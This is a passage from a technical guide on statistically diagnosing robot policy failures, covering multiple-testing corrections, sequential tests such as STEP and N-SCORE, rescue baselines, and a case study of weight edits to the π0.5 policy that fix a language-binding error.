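The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of seven tests needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 7 = 0.007. The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more real effects. It multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Under either method, the pads' p-value of 0.035 becomes 0.25 if it was the smallest of seven.

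Abbas and Seraj applied the Holm correction when seven AI agents each tried to repair a policy's performance on a different task. One repair had p = 0.0037, which rose to 0.026 after correction and was still significant. *NeutronGym* reports more than a dozen tests without correcting their p-values, so it advises readers to treat only results with p below 0.001 as confirmed.

The count of tested causes should include those the investigator leaves out of the report. Trying several success criteria or ways of grouping the runs also makes a false positive more likely.

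### Confirming on new starts

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the investigator can count the tests. Someone who watches 50 failed runs, notices that cubes tend to fall near the end of the swing and then invents a remedy has informally rejected many other ideas. The investigator should test the remedy on starts that weren't used to form the idea, and should choose the intervention, success criterion and analysis before running those tests.

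New starts also give a fairer estimate of the effect's size. With 64 pairs and q = 0.3, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be significant. If the true benefit is 5 points, the experiment can detect it only when chance makes it look more than twice as large.

Sheng and colleagues tested a program that briefly takes over when the robot stalls. It raised success by 6.9 points in 768 pairs during development and by 3.9 points in 3,888 pairs on new starts. Nearly all of the 3.9-point gain came from one of the four tasks.

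An apparent benefit can also disappear in a later test. π0.5 outputs a number for the gripper, and the software closes the fingers if that number exceeds 0.5. In an earlier study, Abbas and Seraj lowered this threshold to 0.4, and success at stacking rose from 23 to 36 of 64 runs (21 pairs fixed, 8 broken, p = 0.024). They later built the same shift into the network and tested it on seven tasks. The policy succeeded in 117 of 240 runs with the change and 117 without it, with 37 pairs fixed and 37 broken. The two tests used different software, so the benefit may have been real in the first setting, but it did not appear in the second.

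In CALVIN-MAX, Pakdamansavoji formed the hypotheses on 672 cases, then fixed those hypotheses and the analysis code before running 1,526 other cases per policy. The new cases supported the main prediction, that timing matters more for perceptual changes than for physical ones, with a difference of 6.0 points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.9).

A set of new starts can serve this purpose only once. If the pads fail and the engineer redesigns them after watching those runs, the next version needs another set.

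### Stopping early

Trials on a physical robot are slow, and checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 can save time. But it also produces more false positives, because p can fall below 0.05 by chance at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding trials because p came out at 0.07 causes the same problem.

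A sequential test lets experimenters check results repeatedly as they arrive without raising the rate of false positives. "Sequential" describes the analysis rather than the policy, so the test works equally well for a policy that issues only one command.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, called STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* It compares two policies by success and failure. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false positives. STEP spreads that rate evenly over the possible stopping points, so a 5% rate and a maximum of 50 trials per policy allow 0.1% at each point. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which combinations of success counts justify stopping. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator checks the two counts against those combinations and either declares a winner or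 continues. If there is no winner by the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a decision.

On a physical robot that folded towels, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. On another task, where the success rates were 28% and 80%, it would have stopped after 8. But when the rates were 59% and 68%, it had reached no decision after 100 trials of each, and a gap of that size would take an estimated 500. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578.

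STEP uses only the total successes of each policy, so it takes no account of which runs shared a start. It also can't use graded scores, such as the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended early stopping to any score between 0 and 1 with a test called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials with scores r₁ and r₀,

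new X = old X × [1 + w × (r₁ − r₀)]

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen before the pair runs. If the first policy is no better on average, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and declare the first policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

When each trial is scored as success or failure and w is held at 0.5, a fixed pair multiplies X by 1.5, a broken pair multiplies it by 0.5, and a pair with matching outcomes leaves it unchanged. Twelve fixed and 3 broken pairs give X ≈ 16, short of 20, although X could have reached 20 earlier if most of the fixed pairs came first. Twenty-four fixed and 15 broken pairs give X ≈ 0.5. N-SCORE instead adjusts w as results arrive.

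In recorded comparisons of two policies on five simulated tasks, with a budget of 2,000 runs, STEP would have used 1,280 runs scored as success or failure. The newer test, N-SCORE, would have used 598 runs with graded scores, 70% under budget. In comparisons on five physical tasks, with a budget of 500 runs, STEP would have used 376 and N-SCORE 286. An older sequential test did about as well as N-SCORE when given graded scores, using 604 simulated runs and 260 physical runs, so most of the further reduction from STEP to N-SCORE came from the graded scores.

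However, a higher average graded score doesn't necessarily mean more successes. For example, padded fingers may carry the cube farther before dropping it, which would raise the average score without getting any more cubes into the bowl.

Both tests assume the trials are independent and come from the same mix of starts throughout. If the engineer runs all the easy layouts first and stops early, the result applies only to easy layouts. Shuffling the layouts before the first trial avoids this.

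## Which causal statement a result supports

Suppose the rubber pads have passed every test so far, including one on new starts. The engineer might make any of four claims about them, but the paired trials directly support only the one in the top row.

| Statement | Example | Comparison that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention changes the success rate | Pads get more cubes into the bowl | Trials with and without pads, on starts chosen without regard to earlier failures |
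| This part limits performance | A poor grip is holding the robot back | The same robot with an ideal grip and no other change |
| This event caused this failure | Run 17 failed because the cube slipped | Run 17 continued from just before the slip, with and without it |
| Repairing this part will help in use | Pads on every robot will get more work done | The actual repair against the current robot, on its real work, with all costs included |

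Any of these statements can be true while others are false. Pads may raise the success rate even though the smooth fingers did not cause the failures, because the extra friction makes up for a weak motor. A slip may have caused run 17 to fail even though the robot rarely slips, in which case a perfect grip would barely change its success rate. Pads that work in the laboratory may also wear out within a week.

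### What limits performance

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim in the second row. General-purpose AI models controlled a simulated robot arm in a laboratory and carried out experiments such as measuring the stiffness of a spring. On five tasks, the researchers replaced the arm's work with software that always completed the operation the model asked for. Success rose from 20% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra, from 0% to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 0% to 70% for Kimi K3.

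When the models instead received a written procedure with the formulas but still had to operate the arm, the rates stayed at 20%, 0% and 0%. Physical operation therefore limited all three models on these tasks. The samples were small, apparently two runs per task, but the differences are very large. These results do not show why any particular run failed.

### Why a rescue does not name the cause

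When a run fails and then succeeds with help, the help may not have corrected the original fault, as the results in *Body and Soul* show. Its system, RoboHarness-Zero, used GPT-6 Astra to supervise a VLA policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The policy failed in 85 of 200 simulated scenes when it ran alone. Before looking at the supervised runs, the researchers labeled each failure by the earliest visible error that took the robot off course.

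With the supervisor, the robot completed 11 of the 29 scenes where it had failed because of a wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong object or skipping a step, and 24 of the 50 where it had failed in execution. The other six failures had no clear cause. The rescue rate was 10 percentage points lower for wrong decisions, a gap that chance could explain. It should have been much higher if a rescue by a better decision-maker were a sign of a bad decision.

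A better decision-maker can compensate for poor execution. Suppose a worn motor lets the cube fall. A supervisor notices and tells the robot to pick it up again, and this time the grip holds. The cube reaches the bowl even though the motor is still worn. Better execution can also compensate for a bad decision. If a policy always opens the fingers two seconds after the grasp, a faster arm may reach the bowl in time.

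Advice based on a wrong diagnosis can still help. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied an AI model that wrote programs for a simulated arm. After each failure, the scene returned to its original state and the model wrote a new program, up to five times. Over 252 failures, the success rate was 85.3% with advice that matched the type of failure, 86.1% with advice for a different type, and 68.3% with no advice.

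The matching advice may still have had a small advantage, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points worse to 4.8 points better. But its success did not confirm the diagnosis, because both kinds of advice contained reminders that were useful for the task in general. Advice that conflicted with the task did harm. When a task required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, advice to grasp objects at the center lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

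### Failed runs that succeed when repeated

The 68.3% without any advice shows that many failed runs succeed on another try. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every start. In 200 runs it fails about 100 times, and if the engineer repeats those 100 starts without changing anything, about 50 succeed. This is a selection effect, because choosing only the failures selects runs with bad luck, which does not carry over to the next try. Likewise, about half of the 100 successes would fail if repeated.

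If pᵢ is the chance of success on start i, and the random events in the two runs are independent, then

expected rescue rate of an unchanged rerun = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

This gives 50% when every pᵢ is 0.5, and 0% when half of the starts always succeed and the other half always fail. The ordinary success rate is 50% in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from it how many failures would have disappeared anyway.

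In a test of robot control software in *AEROS* (2026), one step was designed to fail half the time. The success rate was 49% without a retry and 79% with one. More tries raise the rate further. The first programs in Aphale and Singh's main dataset succeeded 18.9% of the time. At that rate, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.811⁵), which is close to the 68.3% they observed without advice.

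A retry within the same run can also help without showing what caused the failure. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a program that moves the arm back toward an earlier position when it predicts a failure, then lets the unchanged policy continue. This reduced failure rates by 19% to 48% on one set of simulated tasks. The retry might succeed because the arm returns to a slightly different position, because the scene has changed, or because the policy happens to output different actions. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

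To find out what an intervention adds, the investigator has to rerun the same failed starts without it, with the same number of tries and the same treatment of random numbers. *Body and Soul* comes close. In its control condition, the policy ran again on all 200 scenes without a supervisor, and the software repeated the original instruction every 160 steps. The robot completed 17 of the 85 scenes it had failed before (20%), compared with 37 (44%) under supervision. It also failed in 19 of the 115 scenes where it had succeeded earlier.

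The supervisor seems to have made a real difference, since the control reproduced only 15 of the supervisor's 37 rescues. The supervisor had only watched in ten of the 37, and the control reproduced nine of those. The robot also failed under supervision in 11 scenes that it had completed alone, but it failed in all 11 under the control too, so the supervisor may not have caused those failures.

However, this was not quite an unchanged rerun, because it added the repeated instructions. The researchers also did not rerun the original condition on the same machine. They do not report the control's 17 rescues by type of failure, so there is no baseline for the supervised rescues of 11 of 29 decision failures and 24 of 50 execution failures. If the control had rescued 2 decision failures, 14 execution failures and 1 unclear one, for example, supervision would have added 31 percentage points to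 the rescue rate for decision failures and 20 for execution failures, reversing the order of the raw rates.

Such a difference between baselines is plausible. Among the execution failures, the supervised robot completed 22 of the 40 scenes where the policy had completed the same task in another trial, and 2 of the 10 where it had not. An unchanged rerun is also most likely to succeed on tasks that the policy sometimes completes. In *RoboARCade* (2026), AI models that controlled robots often retried a failed step. Depending on the model and its tools, the next try succeeded 9% to 37% of the time after a near miss, but never after the robot had gone for the wrong object. Retries after a wrong object were rare, at 4% to 8% of the total.

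### Testing one event in one run

In *HexaShell* (2026), an AI model controlled a robot through code. An object slipped from the gripper in 289 of 1,019 runs, and 28% of those runs succeeded, compared with 80% of the others. The slips probably don't explain the whole gap, because an awkward object, such as a laptop, may both slip more often and be harder to put away even when it doesn't slip. In a second set of runs, for which the model had written notes on each task, six tasks accounted for 68 of the 82 failures that involved a slip.

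To test whether a slip caused a particular failure, the investigator has to return to a moment before the slip. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of simulated runs at the end of every action chunk. It then continued each failed run several times from these points, with small random disturbances, to find the last point from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success.

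Of 66 failed runs of the VLA policy OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a saved point that gave the policy an even chance of success. When the robot later dropped the object, the last such point typically came 34 steps before the drop, in runs of 220 steps. These runs were probably heading for failure some time before the object fell, perhaps because of a loose grasp. In the other 52 runs, no saved point gave the policy an even chance, which suggests that many of them were likely to fail almost from the start.

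### Undoing an event or changing what the policy sees

After a drop, the cube is on the table, and a policy with memory has images of the fall in its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two effects that an investigator might want to measure. The direct effect of the history is the difference the images make with the cube on the table either way. The total effect is the difference the whole event makes, including the cube's new position.

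Suppose the robot succeeds in 15% of continuations after the drop. From the moment before it, with the fingers held closed so that the cube stays in the hand, it succeeds in 75%. In a third test, the cube lies on the table as it did after the drop, but the policy receives a history in which the cube has been there all along. It succeeds in 25%. Then

total effect = 15 − 75 = −60 points

direct effect of the history = 15 − 25 = −10 points

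The remaining 50 points come from the changed world, because the robot has to pick up the cube again with less time left. An investigator who changed only the history would see a 10-point difference and might conclude that the drop hardly mattered. Undoing the drop alone would show the 60-point difference, but not how much of it came from the policy's response to having seen the cube fall.

As an example of changing the environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite tests in which software agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from code that contained the results of earlier repairs.

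A test of the direct effect needs a history that could have led to the current state. If the investigator deletes the images of the fall, the latest image shows the cube between the fingers while the real cube is on the table. The policy would probably carry on to the bowl and open its empty hand. This failure would not be evidence that seeing the drop helps the robot recover. A robot with a working camera would never be in this situation, so the success rate in it has no bearing on the success rate of real runs. The test would be meaningful only if the camera could freeze in use, and then it would show what happens when a camera freezes.

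### Blaming the earliest decisive error

Testing every event in every failed run would take too long, so many studies assign each failure to a single error. Gao and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, choose the "first decisive error", the earliest error that the robot does not correct and after which the run can no longer succeed. If a run has two causes, they choose the first that would have caused the failure by itself. The rule counts each failure once and prevents the last visible symptom from being treated as the cause. By this rule, errors in operating the apparatus accounted for 62% to 80% of each model's failures, which agrees with the result of their substitution test.

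The rule can mislead when a run contains two faults, each sufficient to make it fail. Suppose a robot fails 100 times. In 60 runs it picks up the wrong cube and then drops it because its gripper is weak. In the other 40 it picks up the right cube and drops it for the same reason. The rule attributes 60 failures to bad decisions and 40 to the gripper. But correcting only the decisions would prevent none of the failures, because the gripper would still drop the right cube. Replacing only the gripper would prevent 40 failures, and making both repairs would prevent all 100.

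Similarly, when Gao and colleagues' software took over the physical work, DeepSeek and Kimi still never succeeded at measuring a lens, because they took readings from a blurred image or misread a position on a scale. In the ordinary runs, they had failed before they could make those errors, so labels from those runs could not have included them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another definition, under which the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. In the 60 runs with two faults, no such step exists. This is less convenient than having a label for every run, but the engineer learns that one repair won't be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that one method that uses this definition has an AI model judge the corrections from the written record instead of testing them.

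An early error may also be decisive only because of what came after it. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots directly, the robot recovered from 76.2% of the first failed actions by the end of the run. Suppose a robot parks 5 cm too far from the table. A policy that can adjust its reach still picks up the cube, so the parking error isn't decisive. A less capable policy misses, and under the rule the parking error is labeled as the cause. The engineer could fix either the parking or the reach, but the label identifies only the parking.

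Whether a run "can no longer succeed" also depends on what the robot is able to do next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a simple recovery script that paused, released any object in the gripper and raised the arm before the policy continued. Of 66 failed runs, 14 had at least one recoverable point when the policy could only continue as normal, and 34 did when the script was also available. An error might therefore stop being decisive once the robot has a recovery script.

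### Whether a repair will help in use

A part can limit performance even when there is no practical way to improve it much. No real arm completes every operation, so Gao and colleagues also tested a more realistic aid, a library of movement skills taken from the best models' successful runs. On 30 tasks, the library raised the success rates of four weaker models by 10 to 27 percentage points.

A repair can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. If b is the success rate before the repair, r the share of successes that remain successes and s the rescue rate, then

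new success rate = b × r + (1 − b) × s

In *Body and Soul*, b was 57.5%, r was 90.4% and s was 43.5%, which gives a success rate of 70.5%. With the same r and s, a policy that succeeded 95% of the time would fall to 88%, because it has far more successes to lose than failures to rescue. It would have to keep about 98% of its successes to stay at 95%.

The study also found that an aid that had helped one policy did not raise a stronger policy's success rate. Harness VLA, another supervising system, relies on notes prepared from a reference run of each task. In its developers' tests, it raised the success rate of a policy called RLDX-1 from 30.0% to 59.2%. With Harness VLA and the same notes, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 29 of 50 scenes, compared with 30 alone. It completed 3 of the 20 scenes it had failed alone, but failed 4 of the 30 it had completed.

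A repair that works may still not be worth its cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether it is worth stopping a run and starting again when a monitor predicts failure. They assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. With OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7% of runs, even a monitor that recognized every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful runs.

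One real monitor caught 88% of the failures, but it caught them late and raised false alarms in 7.3% of successful runs. Never intervening would have led to a smaller total loss, whether the loss from a reset was set as low as two successful runs or as high as twenty. In a setting where the policy failed 34% of the time, a different monitor reduced the total loss slightly. To judge whether a monitor will help, an engineer therefore needs to know the failure rate and the loss from a reset in the setting where the robot will work.

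## One diagnosis from start to finish

Abbas and Seraj's November 2026 study, which measured the noise floor of π0.5, also contains a diagnosis that runs from the first failed trials to a tested repair. A simulated robot arm with a cube, a banana and a bowl in front of it was told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". It usually dropped the cube on the way.

The policy was a version of π0.5 trained on recordings of real arms but not on any of the study's tasks. It received two camera images and the joint and gripper positions, and each of its action chunks covered one second. The tasks ran in a simulator that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboLab*. The simulator logs success and events such as dropping an object or grasping the wrong one. Across 120 RoboLab tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of runs with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones, so it was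 reasonable to suspect the wording from the start.

### What the records showed

The robot completed the task in 9 of 64 practice runs. It went for the right object, the cube, first in 63 of the 64 runs. It closed its fingers on the cube, lifted it a few centimeters and let go well short of the bowl. The policy had commanded the fingers to open in these releases. In one recorded run, it did so three steps, or a fifth of a second, after grasping the cube.

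The command to open came before the fall, so a weak gripper or a slippery cube could not explain these drops. The three remaining explanations were that the policy could not carry a cube to a bowl, that it misjudged when the hand was over the bowl, and that it misread the instruction.

Other runs were evidence against the first explanation. When the task was only to put the cube in the bowl, the policy succeeded in all 16 runs. In the two-object task, when the cube reached the bowl first, the robot went on to finish about 7 times in 9.

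An engineer who trusted the automatic labels would instead have started by checking how the policy recognizes objects. In a survey of 16 runs of this task, 14 failed, and 8 of those were labeled "wrong object first". Abbas and Seraj treat such counts as upper bounds because RoboLab triggers the event behind the label too often.

### Changing only the wording

Abbas and Seraj took 21 recorded moments when the policy had commanded an early release and had the policy recompute each command. They changed only the instruction, keeping the camera images, the robot's state and the policy's random numbers the same.

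Renaming the cube in the instruction did not prevent any of the 21 releases. Moving "in the bowl" next to the cube, as in "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", reduced them to between one and three. The policy had the same view of the bowl under both wordings, so a misjudged distance cannot by itself explain the difference in releases.

Abbas and Seraj conclude that the policy attaches "in the bowl" to the nearest noun, so while the robot holds the cube, the policy treats the banana as the object that belongs in the bowl. The network's attention heads control how much the processing of one word draws on other words. In one head, they found that the destination words had a weight of 0.69 on the noun beside them and 0.02 on the first noun. This fits the explanation, but a network has many such heads, and the weights in one do not show what caused the release.

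A second set of replays gives much stronger evidence that the instruction's wording causes the early releases than about how the policy misreads it. An AI agent working on the same task, without access to Abbas and Seraj's findings, replayed 16 early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the policy held on in all 16. The agent also replayed six moments at which the policy was correctly holding the cube, with the instruction changed to "Put the banana in the bowl". The policy still held on in five. If the policy drops the cube because it takes the banana to be the object that goes in the bowl, an instruction that mentions only the banana should have caused more releases. This result casts doubt on that explanation, but six moments are too few to reject it.

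It was not obvious beforehand that wording would matter this much, because in familiar scenes π0.5 often carries out the usual task instead of the one requested. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, for example, it completed the requested task in only 11.5% of simulated runs where that task differed from the scene's usual one.

### From single commands to whole runs

The replays were open loop, so they did not show whether the robot would finish the task if it held on to the cube. Abbas and Seraj therefore ran the unchanged policy from 32 starts, once with each wording. It succeeded in 3 runs with the original instruction and 22 with the explicit one. The explicit wording turned 20 failures into successes and 1 success into a failure. In a later test on 64 new starts, the policy succeeded in 57 runs with the explicit wording and 13 with the original.

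The paired runs show that the explicit wording raises success, but it could do so in several ways, for example by improving the search for the banana. The replays show that the wording changes the decision to let go. Together, these results make a misread instruction the best explanation for most of the failures, although 10 of the 32 runs with the explicit wording still failed.

Other policies besides π0.5 are also sensitive to wording. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, three other policies had to place a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. They succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction described the bottle as right of the box, and in 2 of 24 when it described the box as left of the bottle. Averaged over all tasks, the first form did better by 12.2 percentage points. But the second form did better for placing a cube behind a bowl, so an engineer can't assume that a wording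 that fixes one task will help with another.

### Writing the correction into the network

Rewording the instruction is the simplest repair if the person who gives it can change it. Abbas and Seraj wanted to know whether the same correction would work inside the network, without changing the instruction. Such an edit also tests the diagnosis again, because it changes the suspected calculation directly. The AI model Claude Opus built the edit. It could read and change all the weights (the numbers that determine what the network calculates) but was not allowed to train the policy.

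The edit copies the effect of the explicit wording. Claude replayed six early releases under both wordings. In each of the first 17 layers of the part of the network that reads the images and the instruction, it recorded the input to one component under the original wording and the difference that the explicit wording made to the layer's output. It then calculated a change to the weights that adds this difference whenever the same input occurs. With one recorded input k and one desired difference v, both written as rows of numbers, the change is

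ΔW = kᵀv / (k·k + λ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the edit from growing too large. A new input x then changes the output by

x ΔW = v × (x·k) / (k·k + λ)

The output changes by almost exactly v if x equals k, and doesn't change if x·k = 0. The real edit does this for 72 inputs per layer at once.

In replay, the edit removed all 21 early releases and left 9 correct carries and 19 decisions from the banana stage unchanged. These 28 decisions were an important check because an edit that simply kept the fingers closed would also have prevented every release, and the robot could then never have picked up the banana.

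On the 32 practice starts, successful runs rose from 3 to 25. Abbas and Seraj then tested the edit, without further changes, on 128 new starts. The original policy succeeded in 27 runs and the edited one in 106. The edited policy succeeded on 81 starts where the original had failed, and failed on 2 where the original had succeeded. The difference in success rate is 62 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 52 to 70.

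The event logs connect this gain to the suspected error. In 75 of the 81 fixed pairs, the original policy dropped the cube outside the bowl. The edited policy still did so in 15 of them, but recovered each time. Fixing a failure does not by itself identify the cause, but here the error that the edit targeted disappeared in most of the fixed pairs.

Any large disturbance to the network might have changed how the robot behaved, so Abbas and Seraj also built a random edit as a control. It changed the same layers by the same amount, but in random directions. On the first 64 of the new starts, the original policy succeeded in 13 runs, the policy with the random edit in 9, and the policy with the real edit in 50.

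This comparison shows that the content of the edit mattered, but not that the edit corrected only the misreading. The same edit raised success from 22 to 44 of 64 runs at picking up eyeglasses, and from 8 to 36 of 64 at placing a cube to the left of a bowl. Neither task involves two objects that share a destination. Success at placing the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at 0 of 32. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the edit may strengthen a general signal that the held object is the one to carry, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, some of the gain on the original task could come from a stronger tendency to keep hold of objects.

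They also tried the correction in other parts of the network, using another 64 starts. The original policy succeeded on 5 of these, and placing the correction in the part that reads the instruction raised that to 55. A simple version at the end of the network, where the commands come out, removed 19 of the 21 early releases in replay but led to no successes when the policy was run. In 94% of those runs, the gripper closed during the first chunk, before the arm had reached anything. Replaying only the bad decisions would have hidden this problem, but it showed up in the banana-stage decisions, where the edit wrongly closed the gripper in 6 of the 7 approaches to the banana.

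### A corrected decision and the same success rate

In another task, the robot had to stack three cubes. The original policy succeeded in 16 of 32 practice runs. In every failure, the robot stacked two cubes and then closed its empty gripper at the top of the stack. It either closed on air or gripped the upper cube and pulled it off. An AI agent made an edit that keeps the gripper open when it is empty and above the stack.

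The edit worked as intended, reducing the number of decisions to close on air at the stack from 73 to 5. But the robot succeeded in only 17 of 32 runs, up from 16 before the edit. On 64 new starts, it succeeded in 39 runs with the edit and 35 without it. In 17 pairs only the run with the edit succeeded, and in 13 only the run without it did. By the approximate formula given earlier, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate is about −10 to 23 points, so the edit may have improved success modestly, but not by nearly as much as it changed the decision.

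The practice runs show why there was little to gain. The original policy reached the third cube in 24 of the 32 runs and finished the stack in 16 of those. With the edit, it reached the third cube in 27 runs and finished in 17. If a perfect edit had got the robot to the third cube every time, and it still finished two times in three, it would have succeeded in about 21 runs, only 5 more than the original policy. The other 11 runs would still have failed at placing the third cube.

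Failure may also have caused some of the closures. If the robot knocks the third cube away and then closes its gripper where the cube should be, preventing that closure won't bring the cube back.

An error can therefore occur in every failed run without being what keeps the success rate down. Before correcting a decision, an investigator can use the log to estimate how many runs the correction would get past that point and how often the robot completes the steps that follow. With the cube and the banana, the robot usually finished the task once the cube was in the bowl, so correcting the release had a large effect.

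The original policy placed the third cube in two-thirds of the runs in which it reached that cube, so its skill at placing the cube seems unreliable rather than absent. Abbas and Seraj may therefore overstate the problem when they say that the stacking edit could not supply a missing skill.

### The slipping bottle and the flat box

Abbas and Seraj sorted the policy's failures into five categories and tried weight edits on each:

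| Category | Example | What went wrong | Successes with and without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language binding | Cube, then banana, into the bowl | The policy let go of the cube too early | 106 and 27 of 128 |
| Perception | Yellow block onto red block | The arm often went first to a Rubik's cube with a yellow face | 21 and 28 of 64 |
| Missing competence | Pick up a flat box | The policy never produced a working grasp | None with any of ten edits |
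| Contact physics | Mustard bottle into a bin | The bottle slipped from closed fingers | 13 and 13 of 64 |
| Gripper commitment | Seven tasks | The gripper output lay near the threshold for closing | 117 and 117 of 240 |

The mustard bottle failure is the closest match to a cube slipping from a gripper. The policy grasped the bottle by its narrow cap and kept commanding the fingers to stay closed, but in most runs the bottle slipped out as the arm moved. It reached the bin in 16 of 96 runs. Abbas and Seraj found that none of grasp height, wrist angle, timing or carry speed predicted which grasps would hold.

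Correcting a different decision on this task didn't help much either. The instruction was to use the left bin, but after a slip, the arm headed for the right bin about as often as the left. An AI agent strengthened the network's response to the word "left", and the arm then went left in 30 of 32 runs. But the bottle still slipped, and successes rose only from 6 to 9 out of 32, and from 8 to 11 out of 64 on new starts. Both increases are well within the range of chance.

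A different decision might still have saved the bottle. Grasping it by the cap was a choice, and none of the edits moved the grasp to the body. If a robot with the same gripper could hold the bottle by the body, the choice of grasp would be partly responsible for the failure.

The flat box was hard to pick up for more than one reason. Its long side is wider than the gripper can open, so at the usual wrist angle the fingers land on top of it. The best of the ten edits brought the wrist to a workable angle in all 16 runs, up from 9 of 16, but the robot still never completed the task. In a separate attempt, an AI agent's edit got the robot to lift the box at least 10 cm in six runs, but the box slipped out of the gripper each time.

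Abbas and Seraj draw a practical rule from these cases. If some input makes the policy act correctly, an edit can copy that behavior. Otherwise, the policy needs training. The yellow block failure fits this rule, because no rewording changed where the arm went, even one that asked for a green block. A separate study, *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), also fits. The robot already had the skills it needed, and when GPT-6 Astra changed less than 0.004% of the policy's weights, success on 765 reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%.

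Whether edits can also repair physical failures is still open. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, test edits that make π0.5 add a corrective movement when it encounters a known kind of problem. They also test a random edit and a version of the corrective edit with its sign reversed, which should push the arm the wrong way. If the corrective and reversed edits helped equally, the direction of the correction could not explain the improvement.

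### How far the diagnosis reaches

All of Abbas and Seraj's results come from one trained policy in one simulator. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as a benchmark on real robots, but they left agreement on individual tasks to later work. They also caution that tasks involving friction and precise force are only as realistic as the simulated physics. The task with the slipping bottle is one of these, so a real gripper might hold the cap better or worse.

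The failure categories are less certain than the success counts. For the tasks studied in depth, the people and AI agents who built the edits also diagnosed the failures, and no independent rater checked their diagnoses. For example, Abbas and Seraj classify the yellow block failure as one of perception. But they also found that the network's internal activity clearly distinguished the block from the Rubik's cube, and that the part that produces the commands made little use of the difference, so another rater might have called the failure a bad decision.

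The evidence that the edit is harmless is also limited. The edit changed 13% of the policy's stored values. Abbas and Seraj detected no loss on any of the other tasks they surveyed, but they tested most of these with 16 or 32 pairs, too few to reliably detect a drop of 20 points.
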